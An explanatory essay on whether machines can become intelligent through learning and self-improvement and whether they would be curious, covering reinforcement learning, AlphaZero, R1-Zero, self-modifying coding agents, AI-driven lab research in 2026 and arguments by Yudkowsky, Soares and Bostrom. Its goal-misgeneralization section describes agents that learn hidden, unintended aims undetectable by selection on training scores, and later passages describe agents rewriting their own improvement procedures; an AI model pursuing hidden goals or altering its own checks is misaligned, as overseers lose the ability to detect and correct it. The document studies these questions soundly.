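# Can machine intelligence arise from learning and self-improvement, and would it share human dispositions such as curiosity?

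## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A learning machine gets its abilities mainly from training and experience, whereas an ordinary program carries out steps that a programmer wrote in advance. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave the classic account of this idea. He wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation, and he estimated that programming one by hand would take about sixty people fifty years, at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day. He proposed instead to program a much simpler "child machine" and then educate it.

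That proposal raises the questions of whether a machine can become intelligent by learning and improving itself, and whether such a machine would also develop human dispositions, with curiosity as the usual test case. A disposition is a stable tendency to want, notice or do certain things across many situations. A workable definition of intelligence is John McCarthy's: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, endorsed it in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The definition doesn't specify which goals, so showing that a machine can become intelligent in this way would not settle whether it would also have human dispositions.

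### Turing's child machine

Turing saw three components in an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and its experience other than education. He guessed that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the starting program could be short, and most of the work would be teaching the machine, which he expected to take about as much effort as teaching a human child. The guess was tentative, and he also considered a child machine with a complete system of logical inference built in.

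Turing thought nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He compared this process with evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

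Self-improvement is a system's contribution to making itself or its successor more capable. In this scheme, a self-improving machine does part of the experimenter's job by proposing changes or judging them. Turing left that job to people, though he expected a learning machine to arrive at some of its own rules of reasoning. Engineers still pursue the educational half of his plan. Sutton, for example, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

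### Reward and value

Part of the teaching, in Turing's plan, would use signals of reward and punishment. The machine's construction would make it less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward. He remarked that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine". (He tried the method on one child machine and taught it a few things, but did not count the experiment a success.)

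Reinforcement learning is the modern form of this idea. At each moment the learner, or agent, is in some state. It takes an action and receives a new state and a number, the reward. The agent has to find out by trial which actions bring the most reward over the long run, because no teacher supplies the correct action. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward, so it determines what the agent learns to pursue.

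In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained very simple agents, each a small neural network in a five-by-five maze. The state was a picture of the maze, the actions were single steps in four directions, and the reward was ten points for reaching a yellow line and zero otherwise.

Since the reward comes only at the end, an agent needs some way of telling whether it is getting warmer. Many agents therefore learn a value estimate for each state, which is a prediction of the reward still to come. A standard rule for learning it is

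V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the current estimate for state s, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate, and γ is a discount that makes later reward count for less. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The first time the agent steps from the neighbouring square onto the goal, that square's value rises from 0 to 5. On the next run along the same path, the preceding square's value rises to 2.25, although the agent has never received a reward there. With enough repetition the two values settle at 10 and 9, and the agent can follow rising values to the goal.

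Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about machine motives depends on distinguishing them. In Sutton's chess example, the reward is for winning, but capturing a piece raises the player's expectation of winning, and that rise reinforces the capture. An observer would see a player who is keen on taking pieces, but the player learned that keenness from experience and nobody put it into the reward function.

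Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, draw the parallel with animals. Evolution hard-wired certain primary rewards, and through learning, things that predict those rewards become rewarding too. Singh and colleagues also point out that the signal that makes food rewarding arises inside the animal, for instance in the dopamine system, although reward is commonly pictured as coming from the outside world. An animal's reward function is thus inherited, and it is distinct from fitness, the measure by which evolution selects among animals.

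An artificial agent has no such inheritance, and its designers can reward whatever they like. Sutton told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary" and could be winning for a chess program or perhaps nuts for a squirrel. He said he would also reward the agent for increasing its understanding of its environment. That would be an intrinsic reward, one given for activities such as exploring, which serve survival or the set task only indirectly.

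### Five sources of a learner's motives

The maze agents show why explaining a machine's motives takes more than the two categories people often ask about, environment and architecture. After training, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put each agent in new mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem but no yellow line, so the agent had to choose by shape or by colour. The test comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021), in which the agent generally went for the gem. Most of the hundred agents in the simpler maze did the same. At least five factors contributed to that result.

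One is architecture, the built structure of the learner. The network receives its picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, so it is given colour directly but has to work out shape. The design that Ramanauskas and Şimşek adopted also has no memory from one step to the next, so no training could make the agent favour corridors it had not yet visited.

The starting weights, the numbers in the network before training begins, are another. The hundred agents had the same network design, reward and training procedure, and differed only in a random seed. When they had to choose between a green line and the yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can learn to spot a yellow line through either grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that agents that relied on green chose the green line, and that those that relied on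 red chose the gem. In a further experiment on plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves the rest of the variation unexplained. The seed also fixed the particular mazes that an agent trained on, and the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the starting weights. The researchers loosely compare the starting weights and the mazes to genes and environment.

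The reward function gives ten points for touching the object, which fits the goal "go to yellow things" exactly as well as "go to lines". If the designers had added a point for each newly entered square, and a memory to keep track of those squares, they would have trained a different sort of agent in the same mazes.

The training environment, meaning the data, tasks and feedback that a learner receives, did not resolve that ambiguity, because the same colour and shape always appeared together during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an even plainer case. An agent trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze ignored the cheese when the experimenters moved it, and went to the corner. Scattering the cheese over a region around the corner during training made the agent more likely to learn to go to the cheese,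 but the region had to be quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

Finally, designers choose which version to keep. They also choose the architecture, the reward and the mazes, but picking among finished agents is a separate influence, and it is the one Turing compared to natural selection. It can only separate agents that perform differently on the test used. A trained maze agent took about four steps to reach an object, against 96 for random movement, and most of the hundred agents stayed competent whichever object they went for. In a later batch of 512 agents, trained to find a white line, exactly one highly capable agent strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line. Someone who selected agents by their score on the training task could have kept that one without discovering its preference.

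These are toy agents, and a tendency to walk towards yellow is a "motive" only in a loose sense. But they show that agents with equal skill in training can have different aims, even when only the random seed differs. To learn an agent's dispositions, one has to observe it in situations where the possible aims lead to different behaviour.

### Pretraining and post-training

These questions now arise most sharply with large language models, which developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large amounts of mostly human text. In post-training, developers turn the result into an assistant with a particular character and skills, for example by showing it answers to imitate and rewarding good replies or solved problems. Developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's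 *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

The five sources apply here too. Pretraining starts with nearly random weights, but by the start of post-training the weights have already been shaped by an enormous amount of human writing. A human-like disposition in the finished assistant could therefore come from that text, from the later rewards, or from both.

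Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining a "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said a zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution built so much in. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate human documents until reinforcement learning can start working. Patel objected that evolution passes on very little knowledge, because about three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a brain. To him, evolution seemed to supply something more like a way of learning. Karpathy replied that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds general circuits for recognizing patterns and solving problems.

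The comparison with evolution takes different forms. Turing compared natural selection to the experimenter who chooses between machines. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, describes a version in which natural selection corresponds to the learning algorithm, an outer process that keeps editing an inner one, as when training adjusts a program that plays Pac-Man. In either version, evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced, while pretraining favours networks that match human text. A network can match the words of a curious person without seeking any information itself. In that case it has learned a persona, a character it can simulate, with its own manner, traits and apparent aims.

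Sutton goes further and denies that next-token prediction gives a model any goal, since predicting text does not change the world. Patel disagrees. Sutton's argument is strongest against pretraining alone. Post-training that rewards a model for finding proofs gives it something to achieve, and Sutton concedes this for mathematics.

### What "curiosity" means

Curiosity is a tendency to seek information, but the word can refer to the behaviour, the motive or the feeling. Psychologists also use it broadly. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an umbrella term for various kinds of information-seeking in humans and other animals.

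The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who began experiments on curiosity in the 1950s, distinguished perceptual curiosity, which a look or a sniff can relieve, from epistemic curiosity, which only knowledge relieves. He found perceptual curiosity in both animals and people, but thought epistemic curiosity was distinctively human. He also distinguished exploring to learn something particular from exploring out of boredom, and doubted that the latter was curiosity. According to George Loewenstein's 1994 information-gap theory, curiosity about something particular arises when someone's attention fixes on a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Ady and colleagues add that the curious person must already have some idea of the missing thing. For example, a reader who comes across an unexplained dark splash on a white wall in a novel can think about "how the fluid got there" before knowing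 the answer.

As behaviour, curiosity is the easiest to establish. An agent that opens boxes, asks questions or enters unexplored rooms shows it, whatever the cause.

Curiosity, as a motive, may be instrumental or terminal. An agent with instrumental curiosity seeks information because it helps to reach some other goal. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the agent learns a fact before making it. Suppose ten points lie down one of two corridors, with equal chances, and an agent may enter only one. Guessing earns five points on average and looking first earns ten, so looking is worth five points. If the agent already knows the answer, or no choice depends on it, looking is worth nothing. An agent with terminal curiosity seeks information for its own sake, even when no choice depends on it.

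One test, then, is whether an agent will give up reward to learn facts it cannot use. A positive result needs careful interpretation, because an agent that has often gained reward by looking may have learned to value looking, as the chess player learned to value capturing pieces, and may keep looking for a while after the reward stops. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie along a continuum, with no firm feature to divide them.

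Curiosity as a felt experience is harder to characterize, even in people. Loewenstein holds that a gap in knowledge is uncomfortable and that closing it is pleasurable. In *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026) review later work that separates a pleasant feeling of interest from an unpleasant feeling of deprivation. They also review a Japanese theory, due to Hatano and Inagaki, in which curiosity about a particular puzzle need not involve discomfort. They measured curiosity by having 687 British undergraduates rate themselves on a questionnaire. Self-report is weaker evidence in a language model, which could give the same answers because it learned from people who wrote about their curiosity. Studies of animals, simulated agents and language models can show what a learner does and, with more effort, what goal it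 is pursuing, but they do not settle whether a machine feels anything when it seeks information.

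## Systems that learned without human examples or helped to improve themselves

Turing left the improvement of his child machine to a human experimenter. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good considered what would happen if a machine took over that job. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

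Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on how hard each further improvement is. If every generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the size of the previous one, the total gain levels off at about 21%. Good's argument makes it plausible that machines could help improve themselves, but it doesn't establish how far that would go.

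### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is the clearest case of a machine that became very good at something without seeing people do it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017) gave it the rules of chess, a general method for searching through possible sequences of moves, and a neural network with random starting weights. They gave it no human games and none of the hand-written advice about piece values and openings that chess programs had relied on for decades.

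The network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with a value v, its prediction of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program follows 800 lines of play from the current position, using the network's output as a guide. The share of those lines that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess p. The program then picks a move according to π and plays on, taking both sides. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

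l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach the search's, and the third penalizes large weights. Search improves on the network's move probabilities, the network learns to match the search's results, and the next search starts from better probabilities. The process needs no teacher because the rules determine who won.

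AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on about five thousand specialized processors. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. In a hundred-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training it discovered on its own the dozen openings most popular among human players. Silver and colleagues trained separate copies on shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost the same settings. The shogi copy beat the champion program Elmo in 90 games out of 100, and the Go copy beat an earlier DeepMind program by 60 games to 40.

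*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. AlphaZero was general only across three board games. For each game, the designers could supply a perfect simulator, an indisputable way to determine the winner, and as many practice games as the hardware allowed, and few problems outside games have all three.

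### Learning to reason from checked answers

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer even when nobody has written out the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, a language model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Humans contributed much more to R1-Zero than to AlphaZero, because it began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was already pretrained. DeepSeek then skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and went straight to reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic.

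The reward had two parts with equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. An instruction told the model to think before answering, but nothing in the reward depended on how it reasoned. For each question the model wrote sixteen responses, and training scored each one against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

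Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, within limits on how far the model may move at each step. Suppose four of the sixteen responses are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving out the format reward). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all sixteen are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

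R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked earlier steps and tried alternative methods more often. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more frequently. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as an "aha moment" and attributes the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation. The same paper reports that accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum response length, so some of the change depended on a human decision.

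R1-Zero's output was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples written in a conversational style, rewards based on human preferences, and a reward for staying in one language. The language reward made performance slightly worse.

### New abilities or existing ones

R1-Zero solved nearly one contest problem in six before reinforcement learning began, so training may only have made the model reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this by allowing a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per try will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a better than 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

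Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared several models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that training concentrated the models on some of the solutions they could already find and put others out of reach. Because a model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach a right answer by bad reasoning, the researchers also read a sample of solutions to hard problems and found valid ones from the original models.

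The "aha moment" has a similar problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, already produced passages of self-reflection when given mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning apparently made reflection more frequent rather than introducing it. They also showed that the common form of the training algorithm artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Responses that grow longer during training are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned for itself that careful thought helps.

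In *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed however many attempts they allowed it, while the trained model regularly succeeded. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles the results. It used artificial reasoning problems so that the experimenters knew exactly what each model's pretraining had included. Even when models had many attempts at each problem, reinforcement learning improved their results if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. It added little when the problems were already easy or far too hard.

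So the reflection was probably present in some form before R1-Zero's training, and much of the rise in its scores may come from greater reliability. Greater reliability is still a large gain in capability, since a model that solves a problem once in fifty tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try was right. But R1-Zero is poor evidence that intelligence can arise without learning from people, because its training selected from what the model had already learned from human text.

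### Setting problems, rewriting code and finding learning rules

DeepSeek's researchers still had to collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained language model writes its own. It proposes small programming exercises of three kinds: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code and rejects exercises that are invalid or unsafe or that give varying results. The same model then tries to solve the rest, and the computer runs the code again to check its answers.

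The proposer's reward is designed to discourage trivial exercises. It is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate, so an exercise that the solver gets right on two tries out of eight earns 0.75. Models trained this way did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems gathered by people. This method used no outside problems after pretraining, but people had designed the three kinds of exercise, the checker and the rewards.

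Another approach keeps the network fixed and changes the program around it. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a program Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses tests instead. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent modifies its own software to produce a new version, which the system tests on programming tasks. The system archives versions that still work, and later versions can branch from them.

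Keeping an archive matters because a change that is useless at first may later lead to something better. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agent improved its working methods and its tools, including those for viewing and editing files, but the language model's weights stayed the same. The agent also couldn't change the process that chose parents and maintained the archive.

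Later systems relax that last restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also modify the procedure that makes their modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers several other descendants, including Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. All of them still need some measure of success, which people have so far supplied.

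A learning rule is a more basic thing to improve, since it determines how experience changes the learner. The previous section's rule for updating V(s) is a simple example that people worked out by hand. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a machine found one. A population of agents learned in many different environments, while a separate neural network determined how each agent updated its behaviour and its predictions. The researchers then adjusted that network so that the agents it trained would earn more reward.

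The discovered rule outperformed all existing ones on a standard set of 57 Atari video games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where 1 represents a human player. The rule also worked in games that were not used to discover it, and a version discovered from a wider range of environments performed better still. Of these systems, this one is the closest to Good's picture, because a machine produced a better way of making machines learn. But the researchers used a human-designed learning method to find the new rule, and did not then use the new rule to find its own replacement.

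### AI in AI research by late 2026

Language models now do much of this kind of work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Its best model in May 2025 achieved about a threefold speedup, and a newer one achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

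In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

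Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's role in all of its research, beyond code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades the company's work by how far AI carries it out. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from about 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story from September 2026. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news account, explains that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned the grade. The 26% is thus a model's estimate of its own contribution, and a different judge might give a higher or lower figure.

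According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

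An eightfold increase in code, or three agents working for every person, does not necessarily speed up progress by a similar amount, because experiments also need computing power and someone has to decide which ones to run. In August 2026 Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, then examined the company from the inside. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speedup. METR would also not have been surprised if the pace were three times the earlier rate, or only 1.3 times.

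Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much research labour it takes to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic has estimated that the gain in productivity would have to be roughly ten times what it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a much smaller gain would be enough, to about five times researchers' normal speed. Redwood therefore doubts that Anthropic's staff are four times as productive, as their own estimates suggested. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives another reason for caution. In November 2026 this research group tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

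Machines have become highly capable by learning, which settles that part of the first question. They also contribute substantially to making their successors more capable, but as of late 2026 no laboratory has reported machines doing this without human involvement. It is harder to say whether fully automated improvement would lead to the intelligence explosion that Good expected. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such an explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing measurements are too weak to forecast where automated research is heading.

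### Why these systems explore

All of these systems try things whose results they can't yet predict. An observer might call that curiosity, and some of it would qualify, at least as behaviour. The systems' designs also show where this behaviour comes from.

AlphaZero explores because of its search formula. At each point in the search, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

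Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, P is the probability the network assigns to the move, N(s) is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move there. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried.

For example, a position has two possible moves, and c is 1. The search has tried the first move 90 times, with an average value of 0.30 and a network probability of 0.6. It has tried the second 10 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.4. The totals are about 0.37 for the first move and 0.46 for the second, so the search tries the second next, even though its average value and probability are lower. After five more visits that leave its average unchanged, the second move's total drops to 0.36 and the search returns to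 the first.

This behaves rather like an interest in unfamiliar things that fades as they become familiar. Trying a neglected move often has some value of information, because the move may be better than it looks. The program adds a bonus that people wrote into the formula, without ever estimating that value. Silver and colleagues also mixed random noise into the move probabilities during training "to ensure exploration", and scaled the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game. In training, the program chose its moves at random in proportion to how often the search had tried them, while in matches it played the move the search had tried most.

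AlphaZero is rewarded only for the result of the game, not for learning something new about chess. It still explored enough to go from random play to beating the champion program. A system can therefore explore effectively and become highly capable without a separate drive to know things, at least where a designer can supply the exploration in another way.

Randomness serves the same purpose in R1-Zero, whose training procedure samples sixteen different responses to each question. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed selection rule that favours agents with high scores and few descendants, so agents from neglected branches are also selected. Anthropic's research agents tested hypotheses to improve a score that people had defined.

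Absolute Zero is closer to curiosity as a motive. Its proposer earns reward for exercises that the solver sometimes fails, which pushes the proposer towards exercises at the edge of what the model can do. This is an intrinsic reward in the sense of the previous section. People chose this reward because they expected such exercises to be useful for learning.

The rule discovered by Oh and colleagues is the most interesting case because the designers left more to the machine. Its agents learned to predict, among other things, the entropy of their own future behaviour, a measure of how evenly they would spread their choices across the available actions. An agent that spreads its choices more evenly explores more. The system was not told to track this entropy, but came to do so through a search for rules that would earn agents more reward, so any exploration the rule encourages is there because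 it helped them score.

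## The argument over whether any intelligent mind must be curious

AlphaZero became a champion without any reward for learning something new, because its designers had built exploration into its search. Outside games, designers can't foresee everything a machine will need to explore. Many people therefore conclude that a machine able to cope with the wider world would have to be curious, much as people are.

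Proponents argue that any mind that has become highly intelligent must have a drive to investigate. They reason that a mind reaches its goals by predicting and steering events, which requires knowing how the world works. It can learn this only by investigating what it doesn't yet understand. A mind that never investigated would stay ignorant and fail at most of what it tried.

Knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could have foreseen, which strengthens the argument. An animal that enjoys exploring will sometimes find useful knowledge that it would have missed if it explored only when it could see a benefit. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that this is probably why animals evolved curiosity, but they reject the conclusion that intelligent machines must be curious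 too. The title means that minds with different origins would not all end up curious.

People who argue that any intelligent mind must be curious infer a motive or a feeling from behaviour. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: behaviour that helps a mind figure out the world, the evolved drive that produces it in people, and a kind of fun that people value for its own sake. He agrees that an AI would need the behaviour to achieve anything difficult. It would probably have to notice surprises and keep attending to them until it could explain them. It doesn't follow that the AI would value discovery for its own sake, and Soares suspects that it wouldn't. He makes the same point about survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if a truck has hit it, so it will reject plans that involve walking in front of trucks,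 but it can do that without fearing death.

### The work that curiosity does

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a curious person feels an urge to investigate, enjoys finding the answer, and approves of that enjoyment. A person watching a raccoon fiddle with a sealed container may also feel kinship with it, which takes further mental machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether a smart AI that lacked all this would choose to add it to itself.

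An intelligent mind would have good reason to be curious if the only alternative were a complete lack of interest in learning. Critics of the argument call this a false dilemma, because a mind without curiosity can still investigate whenever it expects the answer to be worth the effort. A small example shows how much exploration this expected benefit, called the value of information, can motivate by itself.

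Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A always pays 10. Option B pays 30 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 6 on average. An agent that has to choose blind takes A and gets 10. If it can find out beforehand what B will pay, it takes B when B pays 30 and A the rest of the time, for an average of

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

The fact is therefore worth 4, and it makes sense for the agent to pay anything less than that to learn it.

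Often the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Suppose B's payoff is fixed at either 30 or 0, and the agent will face the same choice n times. Taking A every time earns 10n. If the agent tries B first, it earns 6 on average in that round. From then on it knows which option is better and averages 14 a round, for a total of

6 + 14(n − 1) = 14n − 8

This is more than 10n whenever n is greater than 2. With two rounds left the plans are equal, and with ten rounds left trying B first earns 132 on average instead of 100.

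An onlooker who saw the agent pass up a sure 10 points for an option that looks worse might well call it curious. But if the agent has only one round left, it takes A, because it could never use what it learned about B. A second agent, which also counts learning something new as worth 5 points, would try B even in the last round, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. It would give up 4 points on average for a fact it can't use, so its curiosity is at least partly terminal.

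Real situations seldom come with such exact numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a person who notices an odd patch of dirt, has no reason to think it matters, investigates anyway and discovers buried treasure. No calculation seems to justify digging. They reply that people already have a sense of which oddities deserve attention. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about whether their hand is still attached. Evolution built that sense from cases in which investigating proved useful. A different kind of mind could study the same cases and adopt a policy, such as always checking on squawks but digging up odd patches only when digging takes little effort, then adjust it as results came in.

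A mind without human curiosity might choose its questions better than people do. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has had no time to adjust it. For a long time people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning was thrown by an angry Thor. Students who learn the real explanation are often bored by the mathematics, although it is far more useful.

### Why a mind would not add the feeling

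Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not necessarily adopt curiosity just because it is enjoyable. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. This AI can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But it would then spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. Because it chooses by the number of cubes, it declines. A person would refuse a pill that would make them obsessed with titanium cubes for the same reason, even knowing that they would approve of the change afterwards.

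An AI that did care about feeling good would have no particular reason to connect that feeling with discovery, since it could arrange to feel good all the time. Critics compare the proposal to a drug that delights people whenever they open a car door. Opening the door is a useful step in driving to buy groceries, but the drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying them, and an addict might keep opening and closing the door without ever getting in.

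They extend the argument to boredom, saying that a mind can avoid getting stuck without it. Suppose a superintelligence wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible kind, then turn the others into the best cheesecake it had found. A person would find the second stage unbearable. But the AI would have explored for as long as it expected exploration to improve its later choices, like the agent that tries option B once and then settles on the better option.

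This reasoning is convincing for a mind that starts without the feeling of curiosity and judges changes to itself by its present goals. But training shapes a language model's tendencies, and it could leave the model with a taste for discovery that the model never chose. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that instrumental strategies may get mixed into the terminal values of language models, as happened in humans, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. They expect any such instincts to look quite unlike human curiosity.

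Human curiosity combines a particular set of urges, pleasures and attitudes, so a machine is unlikely to acquire exactly the same combination by accident. But a machine could value some kinds of information for their own sake in many other ways, and this argument gives much less reason to rule all of those out.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental drives

The titanium-cube maker is possible only if great intelligence can coexist with a goal that people would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, or goal pursued for its own sake. Terminal curiosity would be one such goal. Bostrom argues that we can't assume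 a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, including "scientific curiosity". He thinks it might be possible to deliberately build one with such values, but it would probably be technically easier to build one that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi.

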